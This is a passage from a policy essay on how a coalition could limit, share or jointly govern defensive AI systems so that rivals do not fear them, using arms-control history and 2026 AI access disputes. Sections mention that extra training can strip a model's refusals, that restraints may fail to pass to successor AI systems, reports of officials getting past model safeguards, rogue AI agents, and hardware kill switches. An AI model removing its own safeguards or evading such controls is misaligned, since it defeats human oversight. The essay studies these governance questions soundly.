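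Secret operations and weapons need separate rules. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins, but can limit the notice to eight senior members of Congress, or delay it provided the committees are told "in a timely fashion". Congress could replace that phrase with a fixed deadline. The most secret weapons work takes place in *special access programmes*, some of which the Pentagon can reveal to only a handful of people in Congress. Patell and Guest suggest prohibiting such restricted disclosure for weapons derived from AI, and declaring that the United States would use these weapons only in response to aggression.

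A rival can read these laws but can't see whether a president obeys the secret parts. It may also expect Congress to approve an attack. Patell and Guest also warn that a law about AI-derived weapons might convince foreign planners that such weapons are coming. Law can help with the third doubt because it usually outlasts the officials who pass it and makes a change of policy visible. But it can't stop a determined government with a loyal legislature.

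### Ways around the limits

A little extra training can restore a skill the model lacks. It can also remove a refusal, because a model trained to refuse to carry out an attack usually still can. Chips that run only an approved copy of the model would help, as long as nobody can move the model to other chips. Active shields need similar protection against tampering. Laws can restrict who may retrain a model, but a government that wants to attack could authorise its own engineers to do so.

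General research ability is harder to limit. An AI that knows nothing about weapons might still invent a sensor or a material that a defence ministry uses to find submarines. Developers could train it to refuse any research with military uses, but it would then refuse much useful science. Aarne and Petrie think that monitoring a country's whole research system might become less impractical if AI running on guaranteed chips did most of the research, though it would still be very intrusive. Limiting the finished weapons seems more practical. A law against first strikes applies to a weapon regardless of who invented it, and the ABM Treaty similarly defined missile defences by their function.

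The *succession problem* arises when AI systems help to build their replacements. A restrained system might help to create one without restraints, so its makers would have to ensure that it passed the restraints on. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of passing them on correctly, the chance that they survive ten generations is only about 60 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance per generation, it is about 90 per cent. Hardware rules avoid some of this risk because they apply to any model that runs on the chips, but a new generation of chips could omit them.

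Successful restraints could also lock in mistakes. A badly worded sovereignty rule might protect a rogue agent because a foreign government was sheltering it. If engineers made the rule impossible to change, they could no longer correct the model, which they may need to do to prevent accidents. Patell and Guest also warn that the same technique could lock in malicious principles.

The ABM Treaty allowed agreed amendments and required a review every five years. An AI agreement could likewise let the coalition and its rival change a rule only if both agree. Each would have a veto, and the rival might block an urgent correction to extract a concession. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always permit certain computations that the parties had approved in advance. If these included patching and DNA screening, hospitals would remain protected during a dispute.

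### Limits that the coalition could accept

The coalition can accept many limits without weakening its defences much.

| Part of the system | Limits | What it can still do | What a rival may still fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DNA screening** | It can approve an order, refuse it or refer it to a person, but has no tools for designing sequences | Screen every order placed in member countries | Scientists could use its list of dangerous sequences |
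| **Patching** | It examines only software that members use, tests attacks only on isolated machines, deletes the attack code after repairs, and has a fixed number of chips | Find, confirm and repair flaws | Rivals use some of the same software |
| **Disabling service** | It runs on separate computers, and each copy needs a key from the owner of the network | Remove rogue agents from any network whose owner agrees | The coalition may have kept an unlocked copy |
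| **Whole system** | Law forbids its use in a first strike, and legislators must approve any change to these limits | Respond to an attack | A future legislature may repeal the law |

The ceiling on chips could be based on how much checking the coalition needs to do. Suppose it checks 20,000 programs a year and each check takes 400 chip-hours. It would need 8 million chip-hours, or about 913 chips running all year, so a ceiling of 1,000 would leave a small reserve. But 400 chip-hours might also be enough to find a flaw in one of the rival's programs. The ceiling would make it harder to attack thousands of programs at once, though it would do little to prevent a single intrusion.

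The disabling service would lose the most, because the coalition could not remove a rogue agent running in a country that refused to provide a key. The coalition could still block the agent's traffic at members' networks, repair the flaws the agent was using, and send the host government the means to find it. An emergency exception would weaken this limit as much as it would weaken advance notice, so the coalition would do better to strengthen its own networks and accept that it will be unable to remove some agents.

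## Sharing the defence with the rival

Even if limits convince a rival that the coalition's system can't easily attack it, the rival is still less well protected than the coalition. The coalition could narrow that gap by sharing its defence. "Sharing" can mean four things, and the rival needs to know which one the coalition is offering.

| What the owner shares | Example | What the rival gains | What the owner gives up |
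|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | The design and files of the flaw-finding model | A defence that nobody can take away, and the skill to attack | Much of its lead |
| **Use of the system** | The rival sends in its software and receives patches | Protection close to the owner's, for as long as access lasts | Ways into the rival's networks, and some secrecy about how the defence works |
| **Warnings** | An alert that a rogue agent or a new pathogen is spreading | Time to respond | Clues about what its sensors can detect |
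| **Benefits** | A vaccine, or a patch that anyone may install | Safety from particular dangers | Money, and little else |

Even an aggressive coalition would share vaccines, since a healthy rival is no harder to dominate. It would also share most warnings about rogue agents, because it wants other countries to stop them. But each repair to the rival's software would close a way in that the coalition might have wanted to use. By Kydd's reasoning about costly signals, regular use of the patching service is better evidence of peaceful aims than sharing vaccines or warnings. Handing over the technology would be stronger evidence, but it would also give the rival a new weapon.

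### Reagan's offer

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which was meant to make nuclear missiles useless, partly with weapons in space. A few days later he told reporters that a future president could offer the same defence to the Soviet Union.

The idea made some strategic sense. In the earlier example, a first strike destroyed 270 of a state's 300 missiles, and the attacker's shield stopped the other 30. Suppose the victim has the same shield, which can stop 40 missiles, and uses it to protect its missile fields. If the attacker fires 300 missiles, 260 get through. If nine in ten of those destroy their targets, 66 of the victim's missiles survive, and 26 of them get past the attacker's shield. The victim can now retaliate, so the attacker has much less reason to strike.

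Reagan made the offer more formal in a letter to Gorbachev in July 1986. Under its terms, if either side wanted to deploy a shield after five years of research, it would have to propose a plan for sharing the benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks failed, it could give six months' notice and deploy the shield without sharing anything.

The two leaders discussed the offer at Reykjavik that October. Gorbachev's reply is substantially the same in the American and Soviet transcripts. He said he could not take the idea seriously, because the United States would not even sell his country oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. He added that sharing SDI would be a second American revolution, and that revolutions did not happen often. Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought its benefits would not be shared.

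Gorbachev had good reason for his disbelief, even if Reagan was sincere. Western governments ran a joint system of export controls to keep advanced technology out of the Soviet bloc, so the offer contradicted their own policy. Reagan would also leave office years before any shield was ready, and a successor might not honour the offer. Walter Mondale, his opponent in the 1984 election, had said in a televised debate that he would not share such technology with Moscow.

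Technical secrecy would have been the next obstacle. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the American arms control agency, warned Reagan in 1986 that sharing would mean an enormous transfer of technology and would help Soviet engineers design countermeasures. The summit broke down over a different question, whether to confine SDI testing to laboratories for ten years. But Gorbachev might have worried less about testing if he had believed he would receive the results.

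### The global protection system

Five years later, disbelief was much weaker. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, proposed that Russia and the United States build and operate a global missile defence together in place of SDI. By then the United States had reduced its own plans to a shield against small attacks, though the plans still included about a thousand interceptors in orbit.

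Yeltsin and President George H. W. Bush agreed in June to explore a *global protection system* against limited missile attacks. A senior group led by Dennis Ross and Georgy Mamedov was to examine a shared early-warning centre, joint work on technology, and any treaty changes the system would require. The group met in July and September.

Russia wanted to keep the ABM Treaty largely intact, while the Bush administration wanted to loosen it to build more defences. Before they could settle this, Bush lost the November election. The Clinton administration preferred to preserve the treaty, and it let the talks lapse. Yeltsin also faced a parliament increasingly hostile to his cooperation with the West.

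Politics therefore caused the failure. The two sides never got far enough to discover whether secrecy or control would have stopped them. One smaller project, a pair of satellites for observing missile launches together, survived until the United States cancelled it in 2004. One lesson for the coalition might be to sign agreements quickly while relations are good, and to begin with something that does not require rewriting a treaty.

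### Missile defence in Europe

In 2007 the United States asked Poland to host ten interceptors and the Czech Republic to host a radar, and said they would guard against Iranian missiles. Russia saw this as the start of something larger. In June President Putin offered shared use of a radar that Russia rented at Gabala, in Azerbaijan, and he soon extended the offer to a new radar in southern Russia. American officials were interested in the data but would not give up the Polish and Czech sites.

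That October the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, suggested leaving the interceptors switched off until Iran had demonstrated a long-range missile, and letting Russian observers into the sites. Russian officials complained that the written version offered less than the original proposal. The Polish and Czech governments also had a say, and they did not want Russian officers based in their countries again.

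President Obama cancelled this plan in 2009 and replaced it with a system to be deployed in four phases. The first three would defend against shorter-range missiles. The fourth, due around 2020, worried Russian planners most because it would have added a faster interceptor with some ability to stop intercontinental missiles.

At their Lisbon summit in November 2010, NATO and Russia agreed to discuss cooperation on missile defence. President Medvedev proposed a single system divided into sectors, in which Russia would shoot down missiles that crossed its sector on their way to NATO countries, and NATO would do the same for Russia. NATO wanted two separate systems that exchanged data. Its leaders said they could not leave the defence of members to an outsider.

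Russia then demanded a legally binding guarantee that the system would not threaten its nuclear missiles, with limits on the number, speed and location of the interceptors. The United States offered a political statement instead and invited Russia to use its own instruments to observe a test flight. A binding treaty would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where many members opposed any limit on missile defence.

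In March 2013 the United States cancelled the fourth phase. Russia had objected mainly to this phase, but its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the cancellation was not a concession and Moscow still wanted a guarantee. Washington had attributed the decision to budget cuts and the need for more interceptors against North Korea. Like Khrushchev's early troop cuts, it looked like a way to save money rather than a gesture of goodwill. The United States could also have revived the interceptor later.

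NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea. The missile defence site in Romania opened in 2016, and Russia claimed that its launchers could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. In January 2022 the United States offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that the Romanian and Polish sites had no Tomahawks, in return for US inspection of two missile bases in Russia. This was a sensible answer to the technical complaint, but Russia invaded Ukraine four weeks later, and an inspection in Romania would not have given Putin what he wanted in Ukraine.

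Before 2014, unequal control was the main obstacle to missile defence cooperation between NATO and Russia. Russia wanted either a share in operating the defence or a legal limit on it, and NATO would grant neither. Technical secrecy mattered less, since the Americans were willing to show Russia how fast an interceptor flew. After 2014, politics made the technical proposals almost irrelevant.

### How access to AI differs

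Interceptors must launch within minutes, so two governments can't easily share control of them. AI services can avoid this problem because software is easy to copy. The coalition could run one copy of its patching model for itself and another for the rival, and neither would need permission to use its own.

A rival could also test the service before relying on it, whereas Gorbachev had to judge a promise about a shield that nobody had built. The rival could submit a program containing 50 flaws that its engineers already knew about. If the coalition secretly withheld one flaw in ten at random, the chance that it would report all 50 would be only about half a per cent. But a coalition might withhold only the most valuable flaws, so the rival would have to plant some that the coalition would want to keep.

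The coalition could provide access in several ways. They differ mainly in who holds the model's *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone running it needs.

| Form of access | Who can end it | What the owner may learn | What the rival may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remote service**: the model runs in the coalition's data centres | The coalition, at once | The rival's code | Answers that help it train an imitation |
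| **Sealed copy**: the model runs on protected chips in the rival's country | Nobody, if the chips need no further permission to run | Nothing, if the seal works both ways | The weights, if it can break into a chip |
| **Open release**: anyone may download the weights | Nobody | Nothing | Everything, as can terrorists |

A remote service protects the weights, but the rival would need to send its hospital and banking software to the coalition for repair, and an aggressive coalition could use that software to plan an attack. A sealed copy avoids this because the software never leaves the rival's country. But it relies on the tamper-resistant chips used for hardware-enabled guarantees, and a determined state would have years to attack them in its own laboratories.

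The disabling service is harder to share because someone has to decide which agents to disable. Medvedev's sectors might suit it better than they suited missile defence. One country must rely on another to stop a missile because it crosses several countries before it lands, whereas a rogue agent runs on particular machines. The country where those machines are located could remove the agent with its own copy of the disabling tool that works only on its networks.

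### Would access help a rival get round the defence?

Adelman's warning about countermeasures applies especially to the coalition's DNA screening. Suppose a weapons scientist can disguise a dangerous sequence in many ways, and each disguise has a 1 per cent chance of fooling the screen. The scientist has a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works in 300 attempts, but only an 18 per cent chance in 20. The coalition should therefore limit how often anyone can test the screen, and it should investigate repeated near misses. Detectors for rogue agents need similar protection.

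The objection is weaker for patching. Suppose a program that both sides use has 100 flaws. The coalition's model finds 90 and the rival's own model finds 60, each independently. The rival can expect the coalition to have found about 54 of the rival's 60, leaving about six that would still work in an attack after the coalition made its repairs. The rival could learn which six by running the coalition's model on the program, but it could learn much the same from the patches the coalition publishes, so access would add little.

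The greater danger is that the rival would use the patching service to find new flaws in the coalition's software. The service could reduce this danger by accepting only code that the rival owns. For software that both sides use, it could report each flaw to the software's maintainers and release the patch to both sides at the same time.

Access to a model may also help a rival copy it. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reported that American officials feared Chinese companies were training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of this, including Alibaba's Qwen team. Letting a rival use a system always reveals a little of its technology, though patches would reveal less than long conversations with a model.

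### The restricted models of 2026

American developers and officials have recently had to decide who may use AI that is very good at finding software flaws. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* described how Anthropic gave a limited version to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase for defensive work through Project Glasswing.

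In June Anthropic extended the programme to 150 more organisations in 15 countries, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand*. The Financial Times named most of the countries, including France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India. China was not among those named. Anthropic had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025.

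People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in August that officials in Beijing thought models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons. The officials also asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes, The Business Times reported. These accounts are anonymous, but they describe the reaction the security dilemma would predict. China could see that companies in other countries were using the model to repair their software while its own could not. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that American AI companies might pass customers' data to their government or military. That fear would discourage China from using a remote service even if Anthropic offered one.

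Although some in China reacted with alarm, ChinaTalk found that Chinese technology media greeted the April announcement with slightly grudging respect, and that some outlets defended the decision not to release the model. The Chinese government has promoted open models and offered technology and training to developing countries. If the coalition shares only with its friends, a rival can gain popularity by sharing with the countries left out.

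America's friends soon discovered that their own access could be cut off. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic disputed the government's account of the problem.

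The European Union's cybersecurity agency gained access to Mythos at the start of June, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026). Within weeks it learned that it could no longer have access, although some other early users kept theirs, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Washington began to relax the order in late June, clearing certain American organisations first. It lifted the restrictions around 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to coordinate its releases with the government and report malicious activity, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model only months later, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

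European officials concluded that they depended too heavily on the United States, though not that it wanted to attack them. A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. France's research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned of a "kill switch".

In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. Rieck's approach would be safer in the long run, but Röttger's is more realistic for countries without enough data centres or electricity.

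Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, reports that Tokyo's Sakana AI and Beijing's 360 Security launched models while the order was still in force and presented them as alternatives to Anthropic's. Their marketing doesn't show that the models were as good. But if an ally responds to three weeks without access by planning a replacement, a rival is unlikely to entrust its hospitals to a service that the coalition can switch off.

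A government that shares access to an advanced model with its allies also has to worry that they will pass it on. *Glasswing exposed a governance gap* asks whether middling powers with such access could refuse to share it if Putin or Xi threatened them. If the government expects its allies to give way, it might prefer to offer the rival a restricted service directly.

### The November chip restrictions

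A rival that can't rely on someone else's model might want to run its own defensive AI, but this requires chips. The United States already restricted exports of the best chips to China. On 16 November 2026, it also moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips in other countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the 132-page rule, whose stated purpose was to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models.

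Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with computing power above a set limit. That limit is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials saw a high risk of diversion. It exempts shipments to companies headquartered in the United States if the exporters report them.

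The limit may leave room for defensive work. Running all year, 750 chips provide about 6.6 million chip-hours, enough to check more than 16,000 programs at 400 chip-hours each, the figure from the earlier example. But China's commerce ministry said that the United States had stretched the idea of national security, and the ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chinese officials did not discuss the rule as a limit on training that spared defence.

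Governments caught between the two countries mostly complied. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help America check companies there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, and his government sought continued trusted access. Malaysia's second finance minister said his country would comply, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale quoted Greg Poling, an American specialist on South-East Asia, who summarised Washington's message to companies that want the best American chips as "you can't have Chinese customers, period". They warned that China might punish companies for complying.

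Providing a rival with defensive AI through a neutral country would be complicated, because the host would depend on American chips and might have to cut off the rival whenever Washington told it to. Placing a sealed copy in China would be even harder, since the coalition would have to send China some of its best chips.

American officials allow China to buy older technology. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Bessent said the H200, which is no longer Nvidia's best chip, was the most advanced one China could buy under licence, and Trump has suggested allowing sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, when better ones exist. Sharing older defensive AI in the same way would reassure a rival less than it might seem to. Last year's patching model may protect the rival from criminals, but the coalition's newest model could find the flaws the old one missed.

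According to The Straits Times, Bessent said that Chinese companies were trying to develop their own chips and had ordered few of the H200s they were allowed to buy. He had an interest in presenting American controls as firm and China as far behind. Still, a country that expects its supplier to cut it off has good reason to accept a worse product that it controls. Gorbachev's argument about dairy machinery also applies to chips, since a rival that can't buy an ordinary supply of them has little reason to believe the coalition's promise to share its best defences.

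### Access that is harder to withdraw

The coalition could make its promise more believable by committing to long notice before it ends access. The June order took effect almost at once, while the November rule gave data centres that already served Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. If a rival needed a year to build a replacement, 90 days' notice would leave it exposed for nine months. But a contract binds the coalition only while its governments choose to honour it, and the June order took effect even though Anthropic's customers had contracts.

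Sealed copies would offer firmer protection because the rival would possess the machines, but it would worry that the coalition had hidden a way to disable them. The American National Security Agency, for example, has long been suspected of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, suggest several ways to design chips that countries could trust despite such fears. One is to pass everything through two security processors, one built by each side, and lock the device if their outputs differ.

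That arrangement would stop either side from secretly approving a forbidden computation. But it would not secure the rival's access, because the coalition could make its own processor give a wrong answer, which would lock the machine. Aarne and Petrie also describe a design in which each side builds the protective enclosure around the other's chips. The coalition could use this to guard its weights, but the rival would still need to inspect, or help design, the part that controls whether the chip may run.

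Even a copy that nobody can switch off becomes outdated. Anthropic predicted in June that models as capable as Mythos might be widely available within six to twelve months, so a sealed copy could soon face attackers with equally capable models. The rival would need updates, and the coalition could stop sending them. The rival would then lose its protection gradually, which would give it time to build its own. The same prediction suggests that the coalition would give up less than it might fear by sharing such a model, since its rivals may soon have an equivalent.

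A rival might feel safer if the coalition depended on it too. China already has some leverage of this kind through its rare earth exports, which many industries need. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China answered the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments then shelved these measures under a truce, according to CNA. Mutual dependence helped each side restrain the other, but only after both had shown they were willing to cut off supplies.

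For defensive AI, a better exchange would have each side supply protection that the other uses. For example, the coalition could provide patches while the rival shared samples and early warnings of new diseases. If the coalition stopped providing patches, it would lose those samples and warnings. Each side should keep enough engineers and computing power to manage alone for a while, because otherwise either could threaten the other's hospitals during an unrelated dispute.

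## Placing the system under multinational control

A coalition that shares its defence still decides what the system does and when to withdraw it. Under *multinational control*, several governments would have to make those decisions together. How much this reassures a rival depends on who owns the data centres and chips, who holds the model's weights, who can order the system to act, and who can block an order.

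Above all, a rival that fears attack needs the power to block one. Suppose it joins the coalition's project, owns a fifth of the chips and sends 100 engineers to work there. Its engineers might notice preparations for an attack and warn their government. But if the coalition can outvote the rival and run the disabling service without its chips, the rival still can't keep the service out of its own army's computers.

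A body made up only of allies may reassure its members. The European Union, for example, whose cybersecurity agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model in June, would have liked a vote on that decision. Such a body might also restrain its leading member a little. Suppose an attack needs the consent of five governments, each of which would consent half the time. If they decide independently, all five will consent about 3 per cent of the time, but that rises to 50 per cent if four of them follow the leader. A rival that sees the allies as a hostile bloc will expect a figure closer to 50 per cent.

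Every NATO member had a say in the alliance's missile defence, but this did not reassure Russia. The short essay *Towards mutually assured cooperation* recommends a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight instead of a race. Katzke and Futerman's alternative to an American-led project is likewise a system of control that includes China.

### The plans of 1946

Governments have seriously considered giving an international body control of a decisive technology only once. In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the State Department asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the two officials who led the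 work.

The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries and plants that made material for bombs, and would do all research on atomic explosives. Nations could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. Barnard and colleagues thought inspectors alone could not police national programmes, because they would have to judge whether a lawful plant was serving an unlawful purpose. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning, whatever its owner's motive.

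The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report acknowledged that, as things stood, other countries could rely only on America's peaceful purposes or on secret bomb programmes of their own. It proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles of an international Atomic Development Authority among nations. A United Nations guard could not stop a powerful host from seizing the plants on its soil, but other nations would then have similar plants on theirs.

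Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a tougher version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He kept the Authority and added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he warned that a state that seized a plant might produce a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

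Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass their own laws against violations within six, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that month. His plan would keep the veto. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private meeting that the Security Council could punish violators but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

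The Soviet position on inspection then softened. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where he would still have a veto. On 30 December 1946, the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *1946*, 1946). The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the plan from going further.

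### Who takes the first risk

Both plans had a *sequencing problem* because whoever disarmed or opened up first risked that the other side would stop there. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, interpret Baruch's plan as requiring the Soviet Union to begin by revealing its uranium resources. The United States could then abandon the process after giving up little, an option they call a hidden American veto.

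Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, made a similar complaint at the time. He said the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. In his view, Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

Gromyko's plan put the risk on the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone checked whether the Soviet Union was building its own. *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, explains that the United States wanted to keep its bombs because it was rapidly shrinking its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe. Each plan was also poor evidence of peaceful aims, since an aggressive government would have been willing to propose the same terms.

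But the order of the steps may not have caused the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the transparency–security trade-off, quarrels over Europe and Iran, and weak support in Washington. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and give them an advantage in diplomacy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked enough good uranium, but the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

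Baruch's stand on the veto attracted a lot of attention, and delegates privately called it unrealistic, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Zaidi and Dafoe think the stand was probably worthless, because if the agreement broke down the only real punishment would be war, which the other powers could threaten without the Security Council's permission.

Stalin's aims are the most convincing explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. This is one man's late recollection, but it fits what Stalin did. A fairer sequence of steps would probably have failed too, though Washington would have learned more from a Soviet refusal of fair terms than it did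 from the refusal of Baruch's.

The coalition and its rival could reduce the risk by taking small steps in turn. Suppose each has to give up something worth 60. If one side gives up everything first, it could lose 60 for nothing. If they take turns giving up five at a time, neither is ever more than five behind. But some concessions can't be split into small steps, and others can't be taken back. For example, the Soviet Union could not have hidden its uranium again after a survey.

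AI makes the problem worse because model weights are easy to copy. Witnesses could have confirmed that the United States had dismantled a particular bomb, but if the coalition hands its weights to an international body, the coalition may still have another copy. Such a body therefore needs control over chips as well as weights.

Governments can avoid much of the problem by starting work on shared control before anyone has the capability. In 1944, a year before the first atomic test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on control. The coalition could similarly invite its rival to help design the disabling service before it works. Neither side would then have to surrender a finished weapon, though the coalition would give up the advantage it expected to gain by finishing alone.

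### Three bodies that lasted

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) calls it much weaker than the 1946 proposal. Urenco is a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can fuel reactors or, at higher concentrations, bombs. Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran communications satellites until it became a private company in 2001.

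| Body | What it controlled | Who could block it | Why states accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IAEA**, from 1957 | Inspections of nuclear material, most of which states continue to own | States that refuse access; great powers that veto punishment in the Security Council | They received help with civilian nuclear power, and the nuclear powers kept their bombs |
| **Urenco**, from the early 1970s | Enrichment plants and the centrifuge technology inside them | Any of the three governments, on sensitive matters such as exports of technology | They shared the expense and secured fuel, and West Germany could enrich uranium without a purely national programme |
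| **Intelsat**, 1964–2001 | A worldwide satellite network | A large minority of votes, which depended on investment and use | America had the rockets, while other members gained cheaper calls and a share of the returns |

None of these bodies took a decisive weapon from a state that already had one. The IAEA left existing nuclear arsenals alone. Urenco's three governments became partners before any of them had a large centrifuge plant, and Intelsat's members joined before its network existed. This is further evidence for starting multinational control early.

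Urenco is the closest model for the coalition's disabling service, because it handles a technology with both civilian and military uses and gives each founding government an effective veto. But its founders were neighbours who did not expect to fight one another, and it reassured outsiders mainly because the IAEA also inspected its plants.

Intelsat shows how a leading state can gradually accept less control. The American member began with about 61 per cent of the votes, but an agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40 per cent. The United States could accept the cap partly because it was still earning money and the satellites threatened nobody. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped set up a separate organisation, Intersputnik. A rival might also stay out of a multinational AI system and help set up its own.

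### Designs for joint AI

Several recent proposals would have a joint project develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better guide than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI will mostly have commercial uses. Those uses help explain why states might join, but they give less reason to think states would feel safe, because sharing profits does not prevent an attack.

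Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers a more specific plan, though its author calls the paper closer to work in progress than the group's usual publications. According to a summary in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, members would agree to ban frontier AI training outside the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

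The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. It could also block any major decision, because the other members would have only 48 per cent between them. A rival with 10 per cent would need partners with about another 24 per cent to vote down a major decision. Much would depend on who decided which decisions were major. If starting the disabling service counted as an ordinary decision, the rival's votes could not stop it.

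The same plan gives the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches that can shut down the project's data centres. These would protect a small founder much better than its votes would. But a rival outside the project would have reason to see it as an ultimatum, because the members would train the best AI together, ban competing projects among themselves and refuse to trade in AI with countries they judged not to be in good standing.

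*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving development to companies and encouraging people around the world to buy shares in them. This would be easier to arrange quickly. It would also give investors in a rival country something to lose from a war, and perhaps give the companies' home country a reason not to frighten foreign investors. But foreign shareholders could not stop the home government from ordering the companies to help with an attack.

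Chips could be designed to accept new rules only when several blocs sign them, so that the hardware enforces each signatory's veto. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing representatives of each major bloc at the factories. Manufacturing machines could also be locked so that they cannot make a different design of security processor without an international official's approval.

Requiring more signatures to change a rule gives the rival more protection but makes a justified change less likely to be signed in time. Suppose the coalition, the rival and a group of neutral countries each have a 90 per cent chance of answering within an hour and signing a justified change. The chance that all three sign within the hour is about 73 per cent. If any two signatures are enough, the chance rises to 97 per cent, but the coalition and the neutral countries could then remove the rule that protects the rival.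 The three could instead require every signature to loosen a rule and only two to tighten it.

Aarne and Petrie also consider rules that expire unless the parties renew them, after which the chips revert to a baseline set of rules. The baseline determines who gains from a deadlock. If it allows the disabling service to run anywhere, the coalition has a reason to let talks fail. A baseline that allows only patching and DNA screening would remove that incentive.

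### Votes, vetoes and emergencies

Suppose the coalition, its rival and a neutral country set up a board to control the disabling service. The coalition's three members have 45, 20 and 15 votes, the rival has 15 and the neutral country has 5. The board must approve any use of the service on another member's networks.

| Rule for approving an action | Could the coalition attack the rival? | Could the rival stop an urgent defence? |
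|---|---|---|
| **More than 50 votes** | Yes, with its 80 votes | No |
| **At least 67 votes** | Yes, with its 80 votes | No |
| **More than 85 votes** | No, even with the neutral country's support | Yes |
| **More than 85 votes, except for pre-authorised responses** | Only by disguising the attack as one of those responses | Only if the response is not on the agreed list |

A member with a share *s* of the votes can block a decision alone only if approval requires more than 1 − *s* of the votes, so the rival, with 15 per cent, needs a threshold above 85 per cent. At that level, each of the coalition's own members can also block a decision, which makes action harder in general.

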